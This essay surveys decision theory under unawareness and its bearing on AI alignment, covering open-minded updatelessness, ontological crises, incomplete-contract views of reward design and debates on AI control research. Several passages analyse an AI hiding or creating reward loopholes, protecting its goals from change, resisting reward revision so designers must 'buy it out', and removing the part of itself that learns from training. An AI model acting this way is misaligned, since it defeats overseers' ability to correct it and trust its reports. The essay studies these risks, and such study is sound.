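Suppose the program learns that drug A can cause dormancy, which its designers consider no better than staying ill. It can only narrow the probability of dormancy, *d*, to between 0.05 and 0.25. If the odds of recovery to non-recovery stay at 3:2, drug A is worth 0.6 × (1 − *d*), which is between 0.45 and 0.57. At the midpoint of the range for *d*, it is worth 0.51, just above drug B's 0.5. But in a common model of ambiguity aversion, the program judges each drug by its lowest expected value across the range, so it values A at 0.45 and switches to B.

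The switch may not last. Vierø cites a model by Grant, Meneghel and Tourky in which credences are imprecise after a discovery and become precise with experience. If reports from other clinics narrow the range to between 0.14 and 0.16, A is worth at least 0.504, and the program switches back to A, having changed drugs twice without any change in its values.

### Is awareness always worth having?

In the standard theory, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. But the economist Spyros Galanis has shown that information can harm an agent that is unaware of something relevant. Another economist, John Quiggin, has defined a value of awareness by analogy with the value of information.

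The value of becoming aware depends on whether it is measured with the old model or the new one. Suppose drug A causes dormancy with probability 0.2, and dormancy has a utility of −1. In the new model, A is worth 0.28 and B is worth 0.5, so becoming aware of dormancy is worth 0.22 to the program. In the old model, A was worth 0.6, so the switch to B looks like a loss of 0.1. If the new model is accurate and nobody else reacts to what the program knows, becoming aware can't make the program worse off according to the new model, because it can still make its old choice.

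Learning of only some possibilities can make a person's decisions worse. Suppose that in the earlier share example, the lawsuit would lower the $100 value by $20, the innovation would raise it by $20, and each has a 50% chance. A shareholder who has thought of neither correctly turns down an offer of $95. A shareholder who has thought only of the lawsuit values the share at $90 and sells, losing $5 on average. A buyer could cause this loss without lying, by mentioning only the lawsuit.

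### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. The first driver to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, might rush into commitments in the same way and then become aware of something it should have considered first.

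Updateless agents follow the policy that was best from an earlier standpoint instead of re-optimizing after each observation. They do well against opponents who can predict them. With such opponents, what the agent would do after an observation affects whether it ever makes that observation, so the terms in the sum that gives a plan's value are no longer independent.

In their game, Alice faces a predictor who moves first but knows how she would respond to each move. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. Once the predictor has dared, swerving is better for her. But if she would dare even then, the predictor foresees a crash and swerves. Her best policy is therefore to dare whatever the predictor does.

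Now suppose there are also "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever Alice's policy is. Her prior credence that she faces one is *p*.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving when dared is better if *p* is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice is initially unaware of crazy predictors and adopts the policy of always daring. The predictor then dares, which her model had ruled out, and it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. Macé and colleagues describe two ways to go on:

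- A closed-minded agent ignores its new awareness and sticks to its policy. This is dynamically consistent, but Alice crashes if the predictor is crazy. It isn't always possible either, since an agent may discover a rule that forbids the action it had planned.
- An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

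If Alice thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, always daring is worth −5, so an open-minded Alice swerves.

Open-minded Alice revises her prior because she has thought of a new possibility, but she still doesn't condition on what she has seen. Suppose she decides that *p* should have been 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, better than −1, so she dares. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. This one dared, so he must be crazy, and Alice drives into a crash she could still avoid.

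The result therefore depends on *p*, which reverse Bayesianism does not determine. Macé and colleagues take the method of setting priors as given, but suggest that Alice might consider the evolutionary processes that could have shaped her opponents.

### How a predictor gains by making Alice aware

The normal predictor knows about both types from the start. He swerves against a closed-minded Alice but dares against an open-minded Alice who would set *p* above 1/10, because he foresees that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. The open-minded Alice therefore gets −1 instead of 0.

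Macé and colleagues call such an agent exploitable. They also define an unexploitable kind of open-mindedness, in which the agent revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, that means always daring. If *p* is 1/2, the unexploitable policy has an expected payoff of −5 under Alice's revised prior, compared with −1 for the exploitable policy. No policy is both unexploitable and optimal under the revised prior.

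They prefer the optimal version and accept that others can sometimes exploit it. That seems right for this game. If Alice had known about crazy predictors all along and given them a credence of 1/2, she would also have swerved, and the normal predictor would also have dared, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. The harder case is an opponent who behaves strangely on purpose to add a new type of opponent to Alice's model. She then has to judge, from an example her opponent chose, how probable that type should have been.

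An open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons. Closed-mindedness may take less computation. The agent may expect open-mindedness to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Others may also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that open-mindedness does not remove the basic trade-off. An agent whose actions depend on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but others can exploit that dependence. A reader replied that if an open-minded agent knows a specific reason why it will be punished for being open-minded, it can decide to stop. If it knows of no such reason, assuming one exists seems arbitrary. This is a good reply for an agent that has time to look for reasons, but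 agents in a commitment race may not.

### Updateless agents that never learn

Alice's prior changes only when she thinks of something new or finds better principles for setting priors. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that ordinary evidence should eventually change it too. UDT is updateless decision theory, and its standard test case is the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays, because before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

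In Demski's version, the predictor comes back every week with the same offer about the same coin. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the agent pays every time, and after a hundred weeks it has given up $10,000 for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads. Macé and colleagues' agent would do the same, since it was aware of both possible results from the start.

Suppose an updateless agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for not being updateless, and the agent then finds itself on Earth. If the lizards' rewards are large enough, it refuses every counterfactual mugging on Earth to please lizards that it knows don't exist there. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior contains many such worlds.

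Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which an agent at time *t* is updateless from its standpoint at some earlier time *f*(*t*), which moves forward without limit. If the delay is one year, the agent pays the weekly mugger for a year and then stops. Demski uses the rule to illustrate the problem and doesn't insist that rationality requires it. On the LessWrong reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, "open-minded updatelessness" means any theory that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

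The main argument for changing the prior is that agents are unsure which prior is correct. Somebody who recommends paying the mugger assumes that the coin is fair. Suppose designers had narrowed the right prior for an AI down to two, and the AI could find out which was better. They would want it to find out and use that prior instead of acting forever on a 50:50 mixture, especially if acting on the mixture would be catastrophic according to the better prior.

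One objection is that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, which weakens that reply.

In the discussion of Demski's post, one reader objected that ordinary agents can also have odd priors, such as a belief that God will reward them after death for not eating apples. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, partly because an ordinary agent can drop a hypothesis when the evidence refutes it, whereas an updateless agent still gives the refuted world its full prior weight. Another reader suggested that worlds rewarding opposite behaviour would cancel out. Demski conceded having overstated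 the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

The most sceptical reader thought there was no general solution, because an agent must either update and be open to traps or keep its prior forever. Demski would settle for a compromise in which the agent accepts such offers some of the time. In a single encounter like Alice's, however, the agent can't accept some offers and refuse others, because there is only one.

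### Should an agent be open-minded about its values?

Macé and colleagues list this as an open question and cite discussions of ontological crises in a footnote. The question matters because an agent can protect its old goals from new concepts, much as closed-minded Alice protects her policy.

The simplest argument for an agent protecting its values is that it judges every future by the values it has now. A later self with different values will usually achieve less by that standard, so the agent should be willing to give something up to prevent the change. People can also exploit an agent that lets new concepts alter its goals. A salesman who wants the clinic to buy a drug that hides symptoms could introduce the clinic's program to the concept of "visible wellness". If the program came to value this for its own sake, he would gain in the same way the normal predictor gains from Alice.

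However, the argument assumes that the agent can tell what its old goal requires in the new model, and the corridor agent could not. Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded agent whose plan is no longer well defined could follow the closest policy that is well defined. De Blanc's translation does something similar for goals, and an agent using either method could choose wrongly.

Protecting a goal can also defeat its purpose. For example, the clinic's program might keep assigning a utility of 1 to every recovery after learning of lasting fatigue. An open-minded program would apply Alice's rule to values and use the utilities its designers should have written at the start, had they been aware of fatigue.

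The analogy is weaker for agents that have no designers to consult. If Alice's prior leaves out crazy predictors, she makes bad predictions and may crash, so her prior can be judged by something other than her own opinion. When a person's values change, the only judge of what they should have valued all along may be the later self, who will naturally approve of the change. Steele and Stefánsson's exception for transformative experiences applies here. Deferring to a later self makes sense if it has the same concerns and understands them better, but this is often hard to distinguish from a change in the concerns themselves.

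Being updateless about values creates a problem of its own, which Demski illustrates with an AI that is unsure whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. It gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, and it will see evidence that settles the matter. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The expected values of its four policies depend on whether each hypothesis is only about the world where it is true or about both possible worlds:

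| Policy | Value counts only in the world where the hypothesis is true | Value counts in both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the AI does best by following the evidence. In the last column, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters, because making rainbows is worth 100 under its prior. One reader doubted that the second kind of value makes sense. Demski answers that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to rule out without learning.

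An agent could keep its old values wherever the translation map is exact and nobody has drawn a new distinction that matters, and revise them elsewhere. It would then still prefer recovery to illness but ask about fatigue and dormancy. The salesman could still influence it by choosing which distinctions to mention, as the buyer did with the lawsuit. The program's best defence is to look for other distinctions that bear on the same choice before revising anything, and to leave the final decision to people who don't profit from the result.

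## Alignment problems treated with the theory of unawareness

The salesman could mislead the clinic's program because he had thought of something its designers had not. Economists and legal scholars have long studied such situations in contracts, and a few writers have applied their ideas to AI, though only some of these writers use the theory of unawareness itself. Most of the formal work dates from 2010 to 2020. Very little work from 2025 or 2026 applies awareness growth to AI agents, apart from work on updateless agents and the debate about DiGiovanni's argument for suspending judgement.

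### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI to an employer. In theory, an employer could align a worker's interests with their own by writing a complete contract, which sets the worker's pay for every action in every state of the world. In practice, contracts have gaps because the drafters don't think of some circumstances, others cost too much to cover, and still others could not be verified by a court. Employers also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or to let a court decide. The paper finds a parallel in reward design for each of these reasons and concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

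Only one of these reasons, failing to think of a circumstance, involves unawareness. The others apply even to two people who have thought of everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention that people may be unable to imagine every state of the world, but they do not model this and take their results from the theory of incomplete contracts. They do address the question of values.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Its designers trained it in an empty room, and after training somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward does not take vases into account. A human mover whose contract also did not mention vases would walk around it. The mover knows that courts and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that breaking the vase could lead to a pay deduction, a bad reputation or guilt.

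Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution to alignment needs an AI that can consult the norms of the society around it when its reward has a gap. They do not suggest building the norms into the AI, because norms depend too much on context. For example, if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be fine, unless the vase is sacred to those patients.

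This values an unforeseen outcome without relying on the old goal or a general attitude to surprises. It works well for vases, which the designer forgot but everybody else knows about, and less well for an outcome that is new to the whole society. Courts decide unprecedented cases by analogy, but different analogies may favour different answers. For example, the clinic's designers could compare dormancy to a cure or to a chronic infection.

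### When one party has thought of more than the other

Some economists have built unawareness into contract theory. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (2012), by Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden and Xiaojian Zhao, describes an employer whose worker has not thought of every way of doing the job. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the employer's dilemma.

Suppose the clinic employs a nurse to visit patients at home. 80% of patients recover if the nurse is careful, and 40% if the nurse skimps. A recovery is worth $100 to the clinic, and being careful costs the nurse effort worth $10 per patient. The clinic can't observe effort or impose fines, but it can pay a bonus *b* for each recovery. The nurse will be careful if 0.8*b* − 10 is at least 0.4*b*, so the bonus must be at least $25. With a $25 bonus, the clinic pays $20 per patient on average and keeps $80 − $20 = $60.

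Now suppose the nurse is careful out of habit and has never thought of skimping. A flat $10 per patient is enough, and the clinic keeps $70. The clinic does better not to offer a bonus for good work, since that might make the nurse think of skimping. But if the nurse habitually follows a mediocre routine, which costs $4 of effort and cures 50% of patients, the clinic keeps only $50 − $4 = $46 by saying nothing. It should then explain how to do the job carefully and pay the bonus. Von Thadden and Zhao call this a trade-off between enlarging the worker's choices and having to pay the worker to make the right one.

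In alignment, the overseer is usually the less aware party. Suppose the clinic pays its $25 bonus for each recovery in the nurse's records, and nobody running the clinic has thought that a nurse might alter them. The nurse finds that altering a record takes $1 of effort. Skimping on care and altering the records earns the nurse $25 − $1 = $24 per patient, compared with $10 for careful work. The records show that every patient has recovered, but only 40% have, and the clinic keeps $40 − $25 = $15 per patient.

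With a flat wage of $10, a nurse who had thought of skimping would skimp but would have no reason to alter anything, and the clinic would keep $30. The bonus was the best contract in the clinic's old model, but it does more damage than the flat wage once the nurse finds an option outside that model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a related lesson from the economics of jobs with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one of the tasks, it may be better to reward that one weakly. Schools, for instance, may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary, because teachers paid by test scores would neglect whatever the tests leave out.

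The clinic could also pay the nurse to reveal the loophole. Evan Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* studies contracts that reward experts for disclosing actions their clients had not conceived of. The nurse will disclose the trick only if the nurse still gains at least the $24 it brings in. If the clinic closes the loophole and pays $34 for careful work, the nurse still gains 34 − 10 = $24, and the clinic keeps 80 − 34 = $46, three times what it kept before. The original bonus therefore determines how much the clinic must pay for disclosure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the same of an AI that can resist changes to its reward. Designers may have to "buy out" such an AI, and the first reward they wrote will determine how much they must offer it.

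An AI that tries to maximize a score would likewise have a reason to hide a loophole unless reporting it scored at least as well as using it. But a high score for reporting also gives the AI a reason to create loopholes, and the overseers can't check whether it has reported all of them.

None of these models contains an ontological crisis. The clinic always knows that a recovery is worth $100 and is unaware only of actions, so it can value altered records as soon as it hears of them.

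### Searching for actions nobody has listed

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and moves the agent, perhaps at random, to another state. The agent usually knows all its actions from the start. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops this assumption and adds an "explore" action, which may make the agent aware of an action it didn't know it had. This agent knows that it may be missing something, as does the agent in Karni and Vierø's later model.

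Whether the agent can learn to behave almost as well as a fully aware one depends on how its chance of discovering a new action changes as it keeps searching. Let *D*(1, *t*) be the chance that the *t*-th attempt succeeds when one action remains to be found and every earlier attempt has failed. The table compares three patterns for *D*(1, *t*).

| Chance of success on attempts 1, 2, 3, ... | Sum of the chances | Chance of still having found nothing after 99 attempts | After 999 attempts |
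|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | never reaches 0.65 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | grows without limit | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| always 1/100 | grows without limit | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

With the chances in the top row, an example from the paper, the agent has a one in two chance of never finding the action, however long it searches. Halpern and colleagues prove that if no single attempt is certain to succeed and the sum of *D*(1, *t*) over all *t* is finite, no method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. This holds even if the agent knows how many actions are missing and the reward for the best one. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, learns near-optimal behaviour. It can do so in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, exactly when the sum grows at least as fast as a logarithm. The middle row only just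 meets this condition.

The theorem also indicates how long to search. For a problem with one state and an allowed failure rate of 5%, URMAX explores until the sum of its chances of discovery on each attempt reaches ln 80, or about 4.4. If that chance is always 1/100, this takes 439 attempts. If URMAX has still found nothing, it treats the list of actions as complete.

URMAX treats any action it has not tested enough, including "explore", as if it gave the highest possible reward. In Karni and Vierø's terms, it gives the unknown the highest possible *v*. The robot that stayed out of the lava did the opposite and assumed the worst. The theorem depends on URMAX's optimism, which ensures that the agent tries everything, but this assumes that the agent can tolerate the failures this involves. Suppose there is a single state, the agent looks only one step ahead, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and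 the agent may fall 0.1 short of the best. URMAX then requires 64,001 trials of each action before it counts the action's effects as known. A clinic could not treat patients this way, although the figure is a worst-case guarantee and far fewer trials might be enough in practice.

Halpern and colleagues assume away the question of values. Their agent starts without a reward function and learns the reward for an action by performing it. It learns the value of a new state in the same way. The clinic's program had no utility for dormancy, but here it would receive one with the first dormant patient. "Near-optimal" means near-optimal according to whatever supplies these utilities, so the theory assumes that somebody or something can already score outcomes nobody has conceived of.

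*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applies the theory of unawareness to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints that had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge. At the finer of two levels of detail, the robot could combine its leg movements into about 282 billion short actions, nearly all of which were useless or made it fall over. In 24 hours it found 89 useful ones and combined them into gaits. At the coarser level, with hints from a human expert, it found 180 useful actions and reached 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for that robot. Rong and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the differences between conditions may be partly due to chance.

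The robot's program can describe all 282 billion actions and lacks only the information about which of them work. Schipper would call that uncertainty, so the robot is not unaware in the economists' sense.

The robot's reward was the distance it gained from the centre, and its fastest gait turned out to be walking backwards. Rong and colleagues were somewhat surprised but didn't mind, since they counted any reasonable motion as walking. If they had wanted the robot to see where it was going, the reward would not have reflected that.

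### An expert who corrects the agent

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) comes closer to unawareness in the economists' sense. Its agent describes each state by a list of variables, and starts out unaware of some of the variables, some of the actions and some of the factors that determine its reward. Innes and Lascarides present their work as a kind of reverse Bayesianism and cite Karni and Vierø. In one example, similar to the clinic's gene, an agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful.

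The agent learns of missing variables and actions from a human expert, who knows the true model, never makes mistakes and wants to help. The expert stays silent unless three things are true:

- Some minimum time has passed since the last piece of advice.
- The agent has been doing badly, or is taking too long to finish.
- A better action than the one it just took exists.

The expert then tells the agent only that this other action would have been better. Explaining why could require listing dozens of variables the agent has never heard of.

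Suppose the clinic's program prescribes drug A to a carrier, and the expert responds that B would have been better. The program can't see the gene, so this patient looks like many others for whom A was the right choice, and it would be wrong to conclude that B is better for all of them. Innes and Lascarides therefore have the agent store the advice in two forms. It permanently records that B is better in at least one state that looks like this one. It may also assume provisionally that B is better in every state that looks like this one. If the two forms conflict with experience, the program has evidence that it is missing a variable.

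With this and two other kinds of advice, Innes and Lascarides guarantee that the agent eventually behaves near-optimally, whatever it was unaware of at the start. In their experiments, an agent that kept what it had learned when it discovered something new learned to behave well faster than one that did not. This gives some practical support to the conservative idea behind reverse Bayesianism, in problems where the discovery did not overturn what came before.

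They also explain why they didn't use a more common approach, where the agent assumes an unlimited number of hidden states. These states have no agreed meaning, so the agent couldn't explain its decisions to a user or ask an expert sensible questions about the states. Ontology identification has the same problem when a learned model consists of unlabelled numbers.

The agent's reward function can grow here, since it may discover that its reward depends on a variable it was unaware of. But it still receives the true reward at every step, and only discovers what that reward depended on all along. The guarantee also assumes an infallible expert who knows more than the agent, which fits a junior doctor with a good supervisor better than an AI whose overseers can't follow its plans.

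### Is AI safety work better than doing nothing?

DiGiovanni's argument is about impartial altruists who work on AI, rather than about AI systems. It relies partly on futures they can't conceive of and partly on a mismatch between their goal and their model. Their goal assigns a value to each complete history of the world, but they can think only in terms of broad hypotheses such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover histories of very different value. De Blanc's agent has the opposite problem, because its goal fits a coarse old model and it needs to apply that goal to a finer one.

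In posts from 2025, DiGiovanni tests the argument on AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. The posts divide possible futures into four kinds by whose values end up shaping them. The table shows how control research might change the probability of each kind, along with two sets of values that DiGiovanni considers equally defensible.

| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
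|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The two estimates differ only in how good a future under benevolent humans would be, and that difference is enough to change whether the research does good or harm. Changing the estimated effect of the research on the probabilities can do the same.

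DiGiovanni therefore replaces the single expected value with a set of them, one for each defensible way of filling in the details. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value in every case. If the clinic's program declined to rank drugs A and B, it followed the same rule. Averaging the expected values would produce a ranking, but DiGiovanni objects that the weights would be as arbitrary as the estimates.

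DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

- To justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value.
- If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
- For any two actions, their understanding is in fact that coarse.

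The conclusion is that impartial altruism gives no one a reason to prefer one action over another, though other values, such as honesty or compassion, still do. The argument does not apply to everyday decisions, because people understand their surroundings well enough that filling in the details differently would rarely change which action is best.

The argument depends most on the third premise. DiGiovanni admits that the ranges are guesses, and anyone who could rule out the value of 0.2 for a benevolent human future would no longer get the negative result in the table. DiGiovanni's main evidence that nobody can narrow the ranges enough is that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps. For example, early warnings about AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that now race to build it.

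DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, because not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that both directions are equally likely. Each discovery should also change what people expect of the considerations they have yet to find, so the balance would not last. Halpern and Piermont's rule similarly treats a discovery as evidence about how much the agent was missing.

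*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that the argument moves from "this question is very hard" to "nobody can form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigate". This is a fair warning against treating the matter as settled, but DiGiovanni's claim is about what people can justify now, and allows that further thought might change that.

The most extensive replies came during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a competition on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, gave first prize to the philosopher Elliott Thornley but did not award the larger prize reserved for an essay that changed their minds.

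Thornley's argument accepts imprecise expected values and shows that they still rule some actions out. Suppose there are two defensible ways of filling in the details:

| | First way | Second way |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 10 |
| Action C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

DiGiovanni's rule can't rank A, B and C against one another. But tossing a coin between A and B beats C on both ways of filling in the details, so an impartial altruist has a reason not to choose C. If people can recognize actions like C, this refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified. One of the judges doubted that people can recognize them, and also pointed out that the remaining actions have only weak support, since an action may be the best on one way of filling in the details and terrible on another.

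Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed making preferences a matter of degree. One of Vinding's measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' value ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the clinic's drug A, worth between 0.28 and 0.68, and drug B, worth 0.5, this gives (0.48 − 0.5) / 0.2 = −0.1, a slight preference for B. The weakness is that the result depends on where the ranges end. If the designers had decided that dormancy could be no worse than −0.5, drug A's range would be 0.38 to 0.68, and the measure would be (0.53 − 0.5) / 0.15 = 0.2, in favour of A. Another judge similarly objected that the edges of such ranges are too vague to support even a graded answer.

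The other second prize went to an entry that argues for ignoring the people whose fate one is clueless about and deciding by the effects on everyone else. This approach favours causes with visible beneficiaries, such as malaria prevention, over attempts to shape the distant future. But it may not avoid the problem of cluelessness, because some people in the distant future will also predictably gain or lose from the choice.

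Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* questions whether the altruists are unaware. West argues that people who hear a new argument often already knew all the relevant facts, and the argument gives them the result of a calculation they had not done. This explanation fits Steele and Stefánsson's film-goer, who changed their credences without new evidence. It does not fit the clinic's gene, because the program could not have calculated a variable for the gene from its old ones.

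## Why the two literatures rarely cite each other

People who write about ontological crises and the economists and philosophers who study unawareness hardly ever mention each other's work. *The Unawareness Bibliography*, which Schipper maintains, listed more than 200 works in February 2025. Only one, the post on open-minded updatelessness by Macé and colleagues, came from the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. De Blanc's paper was not on the list.

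De Blanc's absence from Schipper's list proves little. The list covers subjects as varied as quantum games, election campaigns and a hospital's wireless network, and it includes several papers from AI conferences. But people can e-mail Schipper to have their work included, and some of the philosophers closest to the subject are missing, among them Bradley, de Canson, and Wenmackers and Romeijn.

Reference lists are better evidence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and has one of the longest reference lists on the alignment side. The table compares it with five other works. "The other literature" means unawareness for works by alignment researchers and AI alignment for works by economists and philosophers.

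| Work | Length of reference list | Cites the other literature? |
|---|---|---|
| de Blanc, 2011 | 1 | no |
| Karni and Vierø, 2012 version of their first paper | 24 | no |
| *Embedded Agency*, 2019 | 63 | no |
| Steele and Stefánsson, 2021 book | 65 | no |
| Macé and colleagues, 2023 | no list, but names works in the text | yes |
| Wentworth and Lorell, 2025 | 5 | no |

The short reference lists are weak evidence. De Blanc cites only an article by Marcus Hutter on AIXI. Wentworth and Lorell cite a philosopher, a textbook on causality and three works on machine learning, but not de Blanc, so they also leave out earlier work from their own field. The three long lists are more informative because they could easily have included a work from the other literature.

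*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) credits de Blanc with introducing the problem of ontology identification, and its discussion of the problem cites only one other paper, also by Soares.

Macé and colleagues are the exception. They discuss Karni and Vierø, Steele and Stefánsson, Mahtani, and Bradley. They also took the term "open-minded" from Wenmackers and Romeijn. Their game of Chicken uses a kind of game tree that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed for players with limited awareness, and they thank Schipper for comments. Yet they mention ontological crises only in their last footnote.

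Six well-known works are not a random sample and are too few to estimate how often either literature cites the other. A reference list also doesn't show what its authors have read or discussed. None of these works explains the gap, so any explanation must be inferred from their contents.

### Different words and different readers

The two groups often use different words for similar ideas, so someone who searched only for their own side's terms would miss relevant work. Economists speak of a refinement where Pärnpuu speaks of a change of granularity. A passage in *Embedded Agency* describes unawareness without using the word when it observes that a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities, which its earlier self could not have planned for. Soares wants a system that notices when its training examples carry no information about some aspect of an outcome, and then asks its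 operators whether that aspect matters. An economist might describe this as an agent that looks for refinements of its own model.

The two literatures do share some vocabulary. Economists have long written about "unforeseen contingencies", and *Ontology identification* defines its problem by changes in an agent's model that its developers did not foresee. Different vocabulary also can't explain why Macé and colleagues, who knew both sets of terms, mentioned ontological crises only in a footnote.

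The groups also publish in different places. Of the 63 works that *Embedded Agency* cites, 25 are blog posts or pages on forums and similar websites, which economists seldom read. Karni and Vierø cite journal articles, books and working papers. This probably explains much of why economists rarely cite alignment research. It explains less about why alignment researchers rarely cite the economists, because they do read economics journals. *Embedded Agency* takes the phrase "grain of truth", which refers to giving the truth at least some probability from the start, from a 1993 *Econometrica* article by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In 1998 the same journal published Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's theorem on why standard models leave no room for unawareness, but *Embedded Agency* does not cite it.

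The two groups have also come close to meeting in person. *Embedded Agency* cites a paper by alignment researchers from the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and the same proceedings include Rong, Halpern and Saxena's paper on the robot that learned to walk. Steele and Stefánsson discussed their work at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford in 2020, and the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University funded some of Steele's research. These contacts led to no citations of the other literature in the book.

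### Describing choices and building agents

Karni and Vierø want to predict, at least in part, what people will do when something unforeseen happens. Their agents already make choices, and the theory fits credences and utilities to those choices. *Ontology identification* is about loading a goal into an agent that doesn't have one yet, and a theorem about which utility function represents an agent's preferences is of limited use to someone who has to write that function.

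But plenty of work on unawareness doesn't fit this contrast. Steele and Stefánsson write about how people should reason, not what they will do. Halpern, Rong and Saxena, and Innes and Lascarides, design agents that learn about actions or variables they had not known of. These researchers have the same practical aim as alignment researchers, but they don't need a translation map because their agents receive a reward from outside for whatever they encounter. The aim seems to matter less than whether anyone has to work out the values for the new model.

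### Where the new preferences come from

Karni and Vierø do not specify the probability of a new event, but point out that an observer can derive it from the agent's preferences in the expanded model, just as Savage derived an agent's original credences. Their theory therefore takes the new preferences as given. Their first axiom also requires that in every awareness state the agent can compare any two acts.

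An agent in an ontological crisis can't do this. Once the better medical theory has replaced "recovery", the clinic's program has no preference between the drugs until somebody gives it new utilities, so a theorist has no preference to observe. Karni and Vierø's theory therefore doesn't apply to the program until the crisis is over, which is why it doesn't describe the crisis as a problem to solve.

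De Blanc assumes that the agent already has a new model and believes it, which leaves out the other half of the problem. Each side starts from something that the other tries to work out, so neither needs the other's results for its own question. This seems to be the best explanation for the gap, partly because it fits the exceptions. Macé and colleagues ask which prior an agent should adopt once it has thought of something new, which is the kind of question reverse Bayesianism is meant to answer. Their footnote on ontological crises concerns a question about values, which they leave open. DiGiovanni, whom they thank for comments, also uses the idea of unawareness to argue about what people can justifiably believe. These are only two cases, though, and they come from people who know one another, so they are weak evidence. If the explanation is right, alignment researchers should turn to the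 economists for help with new beliefs but not with new values.

The explanation also doesn't account for why Steele and Stefánsson, who leave the analysis of values to others, didn't mention, even in a single sentence, that some of those others were already studying how values survive a change of model.

### Whether to trust the new preferences

Economists usually treat a person's current preferences as authoritative. If a new parent stops caring about promotion, an economist records the change and doesn't look for a mistake. Designers of AI systems can't assume that a system's current preferences are the right ones. Soares imagines a system that has learned to value mechanical figures that imitate happy people. It predicts that further training would make it value them less, so it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns from training. Anyone who treated its current preferences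 as authoritative would have to approve of that removal.

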